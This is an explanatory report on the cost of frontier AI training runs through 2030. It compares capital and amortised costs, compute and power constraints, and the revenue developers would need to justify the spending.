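# The cost of frontier AI training runs to 2030 and the revenue needed to justify it

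## What is being paid for, and what would count as justified

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training one takes weeks or months on a very large number of specialised chips, and the cost of those chips has risen year after year. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, which itself makes frontier models. The report projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of "hundreds of billions of dollars". AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, and if that continued, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

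Epoch AI stopped short of calling the spending justified. Its phrase was "potentially justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy", and its figures leave a good deal of room. The chapter on investment gives past revenue growth as two to three times a year. That range is wider than it sounds: $10 billion of revenue becomes $320 billion after five doublings and about $2.4 trillion after five triplings. The cost varies as well, from about $200 billion for the equipment in the full report to "over $100B" in the group's shorter summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*

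Epoch AI's comparison is also difficult to interpret because it sets a year's revenue beside the purchase price of equipment that works for several years. Revenue equal to that price might be too little, because it also has to cover salaries and the cost of serving customers, or more than enough, because the equipment outlasts any one model. Epoch AI adds that AI could be worth trillions of dollars if it raised productivity across the economy. But much of that gain would go to the people and firms that use AI, and only what they pay for it can repay the investment.

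### Training runs and why they grow

A *training run* is the computation that produces one AI model, and it usually lasts weeks to months. The model starts as a huge set of more or less random numbers. Chips process text, images and practice problems, adjusting the numbers slightly each time, until the model's outputs become useful. *Compute* means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation that a company does with it. Researchers measure a training run's compute in total *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users.

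Developers enlarge their runs because larger runs have made better models. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and scores on standard tests have risen along with it. Across companies, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores on one set of PhD-level science questions, and differences in design, data and method account for the rest. The effect of scaling is more predictable when one company enlarges a training recipe it already has.

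A bigger training run can also save money on inference later. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times the training compute can cut the inference compute needed for the same quality of output roughly tenfold. In its example, a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could instead spend 10 on each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. Epoch AI therefore expects the two kinds of spending to grow together.

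Competition also pushes companies to keep training new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. He thought there was still a limit to how much training was worthwhile, because each further gain in quality takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, and past some point the money is better spent on inference or hiring engineers.

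### Who pays, and how to count it

A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for a *training cluster*, meaning the chips, servers, networking and buildings that it uses together for a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion upfront, so this cluster would draw about a quarter of a gigawatt.

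The $10 billion is the *capital cost*, the full purchase price, paid before or during construction. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and one run occupies it for three months, a twentieth of its life. The run's *amortised cost*, the part of the capital cost assigned to that run, is then $500 million. (If the cluster sustains 10²⁰ FLOP a second, the run comes to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) Either figure can fairly be called the cost of the run, though one is twenty times the other. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 likewise puts the cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars and the amortised cost of developing each model at only billions.

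*Capital expenditure* is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived equipment and buildings. Here it is $10 billion in the year of purchase and nothing afterwards. The company's accounts spread that cost over the five years, deducting $2 billion a year from profit. A company can therefore report a profit in a year when it spent far more cash than it received.

Developers often rent their equipment, usually from a *hyperscaler*, a company with very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Oracle. These five have paid for most of their building with cash generated by their businesses, but by Epoch AI's count their combined capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and that cash only 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The five had already raised $255 billion from new shares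 and bonds by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Lenders can also pay more directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investment funds and banks committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which gains from the sale, covers part of the loss. Lenders put a further $15.2 billion into the buildings. Anthropic therefore gets the use of nearly $50 billion of equipment and property without paying the capital cost itself, but owes regular payments for years.

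A *compute commitment* is a contract to pay for future computing capacity, and the buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had at least $475 billion of these commitments with cloud companies when it filed to sell shares to the public. Some commitments bind the buyer to pay less than their headline value. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is nearly $45 billion over the full term, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the firm obligation is under $4 billion.

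Revenue can be measured in two ways. *Recognised revenue* is the sales that a company has booked in a past period under accounting rules. *Run rate* is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. If the invented developer sells $4 billion in a year, including $500 million in December, its recognised revenue is $4 billion and its run rate is $6 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its recognised revenue, and is calculated as if no customers will leave. Most current figures are run rates, including the $105 billion that *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives for OpenAI and Anthropic combined in August 2026.

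*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a developer is mostly inference. If the invented developer spends $1.6 billion of its $4 billion in revenue on serving customers, it has $2.4 billion left, a gross margin of 60%.

### Three tests of whether the spending pays

Whether AI spending pays off can be judged by any of three tests. The *model test* is whether one model earns back its own cost. The *developer test* is whether a developer's revenue covers all its costs, including those of models it has yet to sell. The *industry test* is whether everyone who put capital into AI, including hyperscalers and lenders, earns a return on it.

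The $10 billion cluster shows how a developer can pass the model test but fail the developer test. Suppose the model's training run cost $500 million, and the experiments and salaries behind it cost another $1 billion. The model then brings in $2.4 billion after the cost of serving customers, which is more than the $1.5 billion spent developing it, so it passes the model test. During the model's year on sale, the developer uses the cluster to work on its successor. The equipment loses $2 billion of its value that year, and staff, electricity and everything else cost another $1 billion. The developer ends the year $600 million short and fails the developer test.

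If a hyperscaler instead owns the cluster and rents it to the developer for $1.3 billion a year, the developer makes $100 million and passes the test. The hyperscaler loses $700 million, because its equipment still depreciates by $2 billion a year. Together they lose the same $600 million as before, because their only outside revenue still comes from the model's users. Low rent can make a developer look profitable in an industry that is losing money, and high rent can do the reverse.

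Breaking even would not be enough to pass the industry test, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere. *Required revenue* is the annual revenue that covers a developer's costs and a stated return on the capital used. With a return of 10% on $10 billion, the developer that owns its cluster needs $1 billion a year for investors, $2 billion for wear and $1 billion for other costs, or $4 billion in total. At a gross margin of 60%, it would need about $6.7 billion of revenue to cover that total, two-thirds more than the $4 billion of revenue it has.

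Amodei gave Patel a starker version, using figures he described as stylised. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for an overall profit of $2 billion. That same year, the company spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. Patel objected that the profit on a single model is partly an illusion, because a developer that stopped training would soon lose the customers who provide it. Amodei accepted this, but argued that the books would balance once training budgets stopped multiplying. His defence therefore depends on training budgets levelling off, which Epoch AI does not project before 2030.

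GPT-5 probably failed the model test, because Epoch AI estimates that its gross profit over four months as OpenAI's leading model did not cover the company's research and development spending in the four months before launch. However, the choice of which costs to assign to one model is partly arbitrary, and Epoch AI notes that the same research probably fed into later models. Anthropic clearly failed the developer test in 2025, when Epoch AI puts its expenses at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, most of them still to be paid.

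The sums are much larger for the industry test. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a note for J.P. Morgan's asset managers, estimates that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year. The note dates from January and put hyperscaler spending for the year at $533 billion. By June, Axios reported, the five companies expected to have spent about $750 billion on AI data centres by year-end, so the revenue needed has presumably risen.

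### Why the answer comes late

Each of these tests is hard to apply because a developer commits to costs before it knows its revenue. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, Amodei told Patel, so a developer has to decide on its compute for 2027 while it is still guessing at its sales for 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion annualised at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. If the company bought $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold would also bankrupt it.

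A developer that secures too little capacity out of caution has to ration its customers and may lose them to a rival. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's servers could not keep pace with demand, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while many of the company's own payments are fixed for years.

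This makes a single year's profit hard to interpret, because a high profit may only mean that the developer bought too little compute, and a low one that it bought compute early. In another of Amodei's examples, a developer buys $100 billion of compute, half for training and half for inference, and the inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than the developer expected, it uses the spare compute for research and its profit shrinks or disappears. If demand is higher, serving customers takes compute away from research and the profit grows.

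To judge Epoch AI's claim, we first need the size of the largest run of 2030, because the price of the cluster depends on it. We can then add the rest of the developer's compute to that price, $200 billion in the example used in later steps, and work out the required revenue. Next, we look at whether models and developers have earned back their costs so far, then at today's revenue, the growth it would need to reach the required level, and its actual growth. Finally, we consider the delay between paying for the equipment and selling what it makes, and who bears the loss if sales fall short.

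## Estimating how large the biggest training run of 2030 will be

A natural starting point for estimating the largest training run of 2030 is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. It was the largest known run in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question. If the largest run grows fourfold each year from mid-2025, the largest run of mid-2030 would be 4⁵ = 1,024 times as large, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At fivefold growth, it would be 5⁵ = 3,125 times as large, or about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

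A small difference in the growth rate thus triples the answer, and past data don't establish which rate to use. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Its two forecasts for 2030 are at the low end of that range. The 2025 report projects 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of that time, which is almost exactly five years of growth at four times a year. Starting from Grok 4, that gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The later forecast is 2.5 times the earlier one, which is only eight months of growth at four times a year.

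### Whether the trend has held

If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use between 4 × 10²⁷ and 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody outside the companies can check this properly, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. An informal estimate for the largest models of 2026 is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well below the trend. This estimate may be too low, because it covers the first stage of training better than the later ones and leaves out unreleased models.

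At least one developer fell below the trend for a while. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably reverse this. One company's pause also matters less as more companies train at this scale. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

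The lower estimate for 2026 changes the 2030 forecast less than one might expect. Growth of fourfold a year from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 gives 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, close to the 2024 figure. Fivefold growth gives 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A shortfall now is mostly a reason to prefer the older and smaller of Epoch AI's two numbers.

### Where the growth came from

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, using faster chips or lasting longer. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.35 a year. Together these increase training compute 1.9 times a year. For it to grow four or five times a year, developers also had to increase their spending on chips 2.1 to 2.6 times a year. If chip prices had stayed constant, the factor of 1.35 would come entirely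 from faster chips and the factor of 2.1 to 2.6 entirely from more chips.

Longer runs are the cheapest of these sources of growth, since the developer already has the chips, but they stop being worthwhile at around nine months because a long run locks in old methods. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. A dollar also buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so a budget goes about four times as far (3 × 1.35 = 4.05) if the developer waits a year.

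Suppose the release date is fixed and the developer chooses when to start training. A run of T years does work proportional to T, but its methods and chips are T years old at release, so its value is proportional to T ÷ 4.05ᵀ. The value is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. A twelve-month run would be worth about 6% less, and an eighteen-month run would be worth less than a six-month one. The inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI's interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

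On its trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval is again wide, from August 2025 to September 2029. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate of how long the largest runs take. If they still take that long, the later part of the interval looks more plausible, because a run length of 3.5 months, growing 1.4 times a year, would not reach 8.6 months until mid-2029.

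Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from fourfold to 2.9-fold a year unless developers add chips faster to compensate. If runs stopped lengthening in May 2027 and developers did not compensate, the forecast extrapolated from Grok 4 would drop from 5 × 10²⁹ to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### How many chips the run would need

The usual unit for counting AI chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision (a measure of how many digits the chip keeps for each number). Chips never work at full speed for a whole run, because they wait for data and for one another. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, by Epoch AI's figures, which is 40% of the chips' maximum.

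At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds, that comes to 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing 2 × 10²⁹ by this gives about 32 million chips, 2,000 times as many as Llama's run used. Each assumption moves the result in proportion:

| Change from the base case | H100-class chips needed |
|---|---|
| Base case: 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 180 days | 32 million |
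| 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's speed | 16 million |
| 30% utilisation | 43 million |
| 100-day run | 58 million |
| 8.6-month run | 22 million |
| 8-bit precision and an 8.6-month run | 11 million |
| 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 80 million |

The number of physical chips in 2030 would be smaller, because each will be faster than an H100. Epoch AI also expects developers to have moved to 8-bit training by then, so the 16-bit base case probably overstates the count. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit changes the count as much as extending the run from three months to six.

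### What could keep the run smaller

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked how large a run four physical constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply available to one run | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
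| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint. An H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 32 million of them would need 55 gigawatts, more than the capacity of all US data centres in 2024. Epoch AI expects chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030 and 8-bit training to double that, which would reduce the requirement to about 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's own estimate is 6 gigawatts because it assumes a somewhat longer run.

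By Epoch AI's central estimate, one developer could narrowly get 6 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that US data centres grow to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that uses other than AI take 60. The best-supplied company gets a third of the remaining 30 and devotes 80% of its share to one run, which gives the run 8 gigawatts. Each step is a guess, and a modest change in two of them would leave too little power for the run. For comparison, the most energy-intensive industrial plants, such as aluminium smelters, draw not much more than a gigawatt.

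A single site is unlikely to be enough for the largest run of 2030. Epoch AI calculated that a 5-gigawatt campus would need more than 300 days to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is longer than is worthwhile. The developer would more likely split the run across several data centres connected by very fast links. Epoch AI thinks that if the current trend in these links continues, they could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

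A developer that needs more electricity than the grid can spare has to arrange new supply three to five years ahead, and the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. For a run that starts in early 2030, the developer has to order the power between early 2025 and early 2027. Developers that have not already done so are nearly out of time, and they would be ordering before they know how well the models of 2027 and 2028 sell. As clusters grow, more of them will need new power, and each increase in size will take longer to arrange than the last.

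Chip supply allows more room, although less than the table suggests. Manufacturers are short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI expected the world's installed AI computing capacity to grow 2.3 times a year, or 64-fold over five years. The largest run would grow 1,000-fold over the same period if it grew fourfold a year. A frontier run occupied about 2.5% of world capacity at the time of the report. That share would have to rise to 39% by 2030, or to about 20% if runs doubled in length. At fivefold growth with no lengthening, a single run would need more chips than the world has, which is a strong reason to prefer the fourfold estimate. Even at fourfold growth, one company would have to control a very large share of the world's supply.

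Data could also run short, since the low end of Epoch AI's range is under a third of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, and images, audio and video might triple the usable amount. Beyond that, developers would have to repeat data or use text generated by models. Epoch AI considers this manageable, partly because reasoning training already turns compute into new training data. The last constraint in the table is that a model must finish one adjustment before it starts the next. Past some size, extra chips therefore no longer speed up the run, but that size is well above any forecast for 2030.

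Even if the chips and power exist, growth could slow after about 2028 because no developer can afford to keep doubling its budget. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.35 times a year. If compute grows fourfold a year from mid-2025 to mid-2028 and then at that slower rate for two years, the largest run in 2030 would use about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a reasonable low case. The 1,000-fold forecast of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is a reasonable high case, and 2 × 10²⁹ lies between them.

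### What better training methods would change

Total FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, and better methods produce a better model from the same amount. There are signs that these methods improved quickly in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It measures this by *log-perplexity*, also called loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester records the probability it gave to the fourth. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities across a text, so lower is better.

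OpenAI tested the models on its own code. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a 37% chance, and the latest models give it more than 45%.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

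This does not establish a sevenfold gain in efficiency, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. That would explain the fall without a sudden leap in methods. The scores fit this account fairly well, since they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also notes that the test set is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the scores.

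Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, and METR found no matching change in the trend of two broader indices of model capability. Loss also doesn't measure the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives this as a reason for caution about using loss to set limits on AI development.

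Estimates of longer-run efficiency gains also disagree. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 a year, while Epoch AI estimates a factor of three. However, Patel and Han's largest runs were about 20 billion times smaller than the one forecast for 2030.

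By 2030, a model that would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train with 2026 methods would need about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at Patel and Han's rate of progress. At Epoch AI's rate, it would need 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only five times as much as Grok 4. If customers would pay enough for a model of that quality, a developer could earn the same revenue with a far smaller cluster.

More efficient training methods might not make the largest runs smaller, because competitors would have those methods too, and the one with more chips could still train a better model. Efficiency was already improving quickly while the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five each year, and developers mostly used the gains to build better models. GPT-5 is the main exception, and it came when a different stage of training offered a better return.

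Faster algorithmic progress could even increase the number of chips needed, because it shortens the optimal length of a training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the optimal length would fall from 8.6 months to 5.7. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need 33 million H100-class chips instead of 22 million.

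## Putting a price on the run

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the chips and time the run used. The most thorough attempt is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University. It prices models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, using three methods that give quite different totals.

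### Three ways to cost a run

The method they prefer charges the run for the value that its hardware loses during training, and adds the electricity. It starts from the purchase price. A server costs about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network between servers adds another 23%, so $10,000 of chips means about $20,000 of cluster. The method then assumes that hardware loses 28% of its remaining value each year, because newer chips do more work for the same money. The charge for each chip is approximately:

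start value × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate that produces a 28% annual loss. Equipment that cost $20,000 is worth about $14,500 after a year, and a three-month training run that begins then uses up about $1,170 of that.

The second method multiplies the hours the chips ran by the hourly price of renting them from a cloud company. It needs less information, because the rent covers electricity and networking. But rent also includes the cloud company's profit, and large developers either own their chips or negotiate private rates. On average, this method gave costs about twice as high as the first.

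The third method covers the whole development of a model. It includes experiments and failed attempts, which bring total compute to 1.2–4 times that of the final run, and the pay of research staff, including equity. The study applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) puts hardware at 47–67% of the total, staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. The 49% staff figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high, because Google makes its own chips cheaply and listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done little. Epoch AI expects hardware's share to rise as clusters grow, although it has little data on staff costs.

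Across 45 models, the amortised cost of the final run, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A later revision of the paper uses 41 models and gives the same rate. Excluding models trained on Google's chips, which have no market price because Google does not sell them, the cost grew by a factor of about three a year.

Capital and amortised costs can differ widely. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost a twentieth of that, $40 million, including electricity. Development as a whole, including experiments, used up about $90 million of hardware.

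### The purchase price of the 2030 cluster

One way to estimate the hardware cost of the leading cluster in 2030 is to extend its past growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that this cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. In March 2025 the leading cluster was xAI's Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware drawing 300 megawatts. Another 5¼ years of that growth gives $7 billion × 1.9^5.25, or about $200 billion, in June 2030, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The paper projects that the leading cluster will then have 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts.

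The other way starts from electricity. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will each need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. At the $38 billion per gigawatt it estimated in May 2026, the cluster would cost $380 billion, nearly twice as much.

Most of this gap exists because the $200 billion covers only hardware, while the $38 billion also covers the building, its cooling and its grid connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion (68%) is for hardware.

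The two figures may also count gigawatts differently. Epoch AI calculated the $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment, but a whole site needs about 1.3 times as much power as its equipment, mainly for cooling. If the projected 10 gigawatts covers the whole site, the equipment uses 7.7 gigawatts and the full cost falls to about $290 billion. Hardware, at 68% of that, would cost about $200 billion, which matches the trend. The inputs are too rough for such a close match to be expected, but it suggests that the two methods agree on the cost of hardware and that buildings would add roughly $90 billion.

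The larger uncertainty is how fast clusters will grow. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million in March 2023, so growth at that rate would bring the price to about $600 billion by mid-2030. The low end of the interval gives about $170 billion, and the high end more than $2 trillion.

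Construction plans also suggest costs above the 1.9-fold trend. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater data centre to cost more than $100 billion by its completion in September 2027. If hardware makes up 68% of that, it will cost about $70 billion, twice the $35 billion that the trend implies for that date. However, Microsoft may not use the whole site for one training run, so this is weaker evidence about the cost of a run than about the cost of a data centre.

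A smaller run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the middle forecast, would need about 6 gigawatts. A cluster of that size would cost $175 billion to $228 billion including buildings, depending on whether the 6 gigawatts includes cooling. A $200 billion cluster is therefore a reasonable example for this run, but the largest run that Epoch AI projects would probably cost more.

### What a gigawatt costs

The price per gigawatt depends heavily on the chip generation and on who gives the estimate. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put it at up to $50 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Information. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Nvidia had already used in 2025, and said the cost would soon be $80 billion to $100 billion. In August he told investors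 on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that a gigawatt cost $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier.

Huang knew the market well, but he had an interest in giving a high figure, because Nvidia sells much of the equipment inside these data centres and he was describing the size of its opportunity. On the same call, the company put its potential revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for its Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), $25 billion for Blackwell, which followed, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which began shipping that month. Huang resigned in November 2026, shortly before the company reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

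Outside estimates are lower. The Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, when Nvidia was giving $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later chips. That was at least partly right, since Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (June 2026) gives a figure of up to $47 billion for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It counts 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

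| Estimate | Chips | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, November 2025 | Blackwell | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical large US site | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Blackwell | $38 billion |
| Wccftech, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | Up to $47 billion |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | Vera Rubin | $60 billion |

At $60 billion per gigawatt, a 10-gigawatt cluster would cost $600 billion, and at $100 billion it would cost $1 trillion. But a more expensive gigawatt also does more computing. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the best Blackwell systems, while Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises only 1.6 times. The gain in training is probably far smaller than 30 times, but if it exceeds the rise in price, the same run becomes cheaper. The 10-gigawatt projection is based on past trends, in which computing per watt improved by about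 a third each year, so multiplying it by the price per gigawatt of much more efficient chips would overstate the cost of a run of fixed size.

Prices could also fall if Nvidia faced stronger competition. Its gross margin is about 75%, so supplying $40 billion of equipment costs it only about $10 billion directly. Developers that design their own chips avoid some of that margin. Google's 2021 TPU v4 chip cost roughly $2,200 to make, according to Cottier and colleagues' low estimate, while a comparable chip would have sold for about $12,100 on the open market. But for now, prices are rising. Memory is scarce, and Nvidia told investors in August that it would charge more from the start of its next financial year.

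### From purchase price to the cost of one run

If a run occupies a $200 billion cluster for six months of a five-year life, its amortised cost is:

$200 billion × (0.5 ÷ 5) = $20 billion

Electricity would add about $3 billion, assuming the site draws 9 gigawatts throughout the run at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Epoch AI's cost model. Renting the cluster at public cloud prices might cost a developer about twice as much as owning it, if the ratio Cottier and colleagues found still holds.

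Spreading the cost evenly probably charges too little for a run on new equipment. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its remaining value each year. At that rate, a new $200 billion cluster loses about $30 billion in its first six months. The charge for the same run would be about $22 billion if it started when the cluster was a year old. Even depreciation is simpler, and the $20 billion it gives is close enough to use as the example.

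Buildings matter much less to the amortised cost than to the capital cost, because they outlast the chips. Nvidia says that one campus planned for OpenAI could host several generations of equipment over 20 years. If the $90 billion of buildings lasts that long, six months of use costs about $2 billion. Including buildings would raise the capital cost by about 45%, but the run's amortised cost by only about 11%.

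Confusing the two kinds of cost causes a tenfold error in this example. Comparing the full $200 billion with the revenue of one model counts the cost of nine other half-year periods of use against that model. Assuming that the developer needs to find only the run's $20 billion is the opposite error, because somebody must pay the whole $200 billion before or during construction.

Forecasts of training cost are easy to misread when they don't specify capital or amortised cost. In August 2023, Amodei said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (quoted in Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). This was close as a forecast of capital cost, since the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, but more than ten times too high as a forecast of amortised cost, which Epoch AI put at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

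Epoch AI projects that the amortised cost of developing a model in 2030 will be billions of dollars, but "tens of billions" would be a better description. A run on a $200 billion cluster would cost less than $10 billion only if it finished in under three months. And if amortised cost keeps growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it will reach about $23 billion by mid-2030.

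### How long AI chips keep their value

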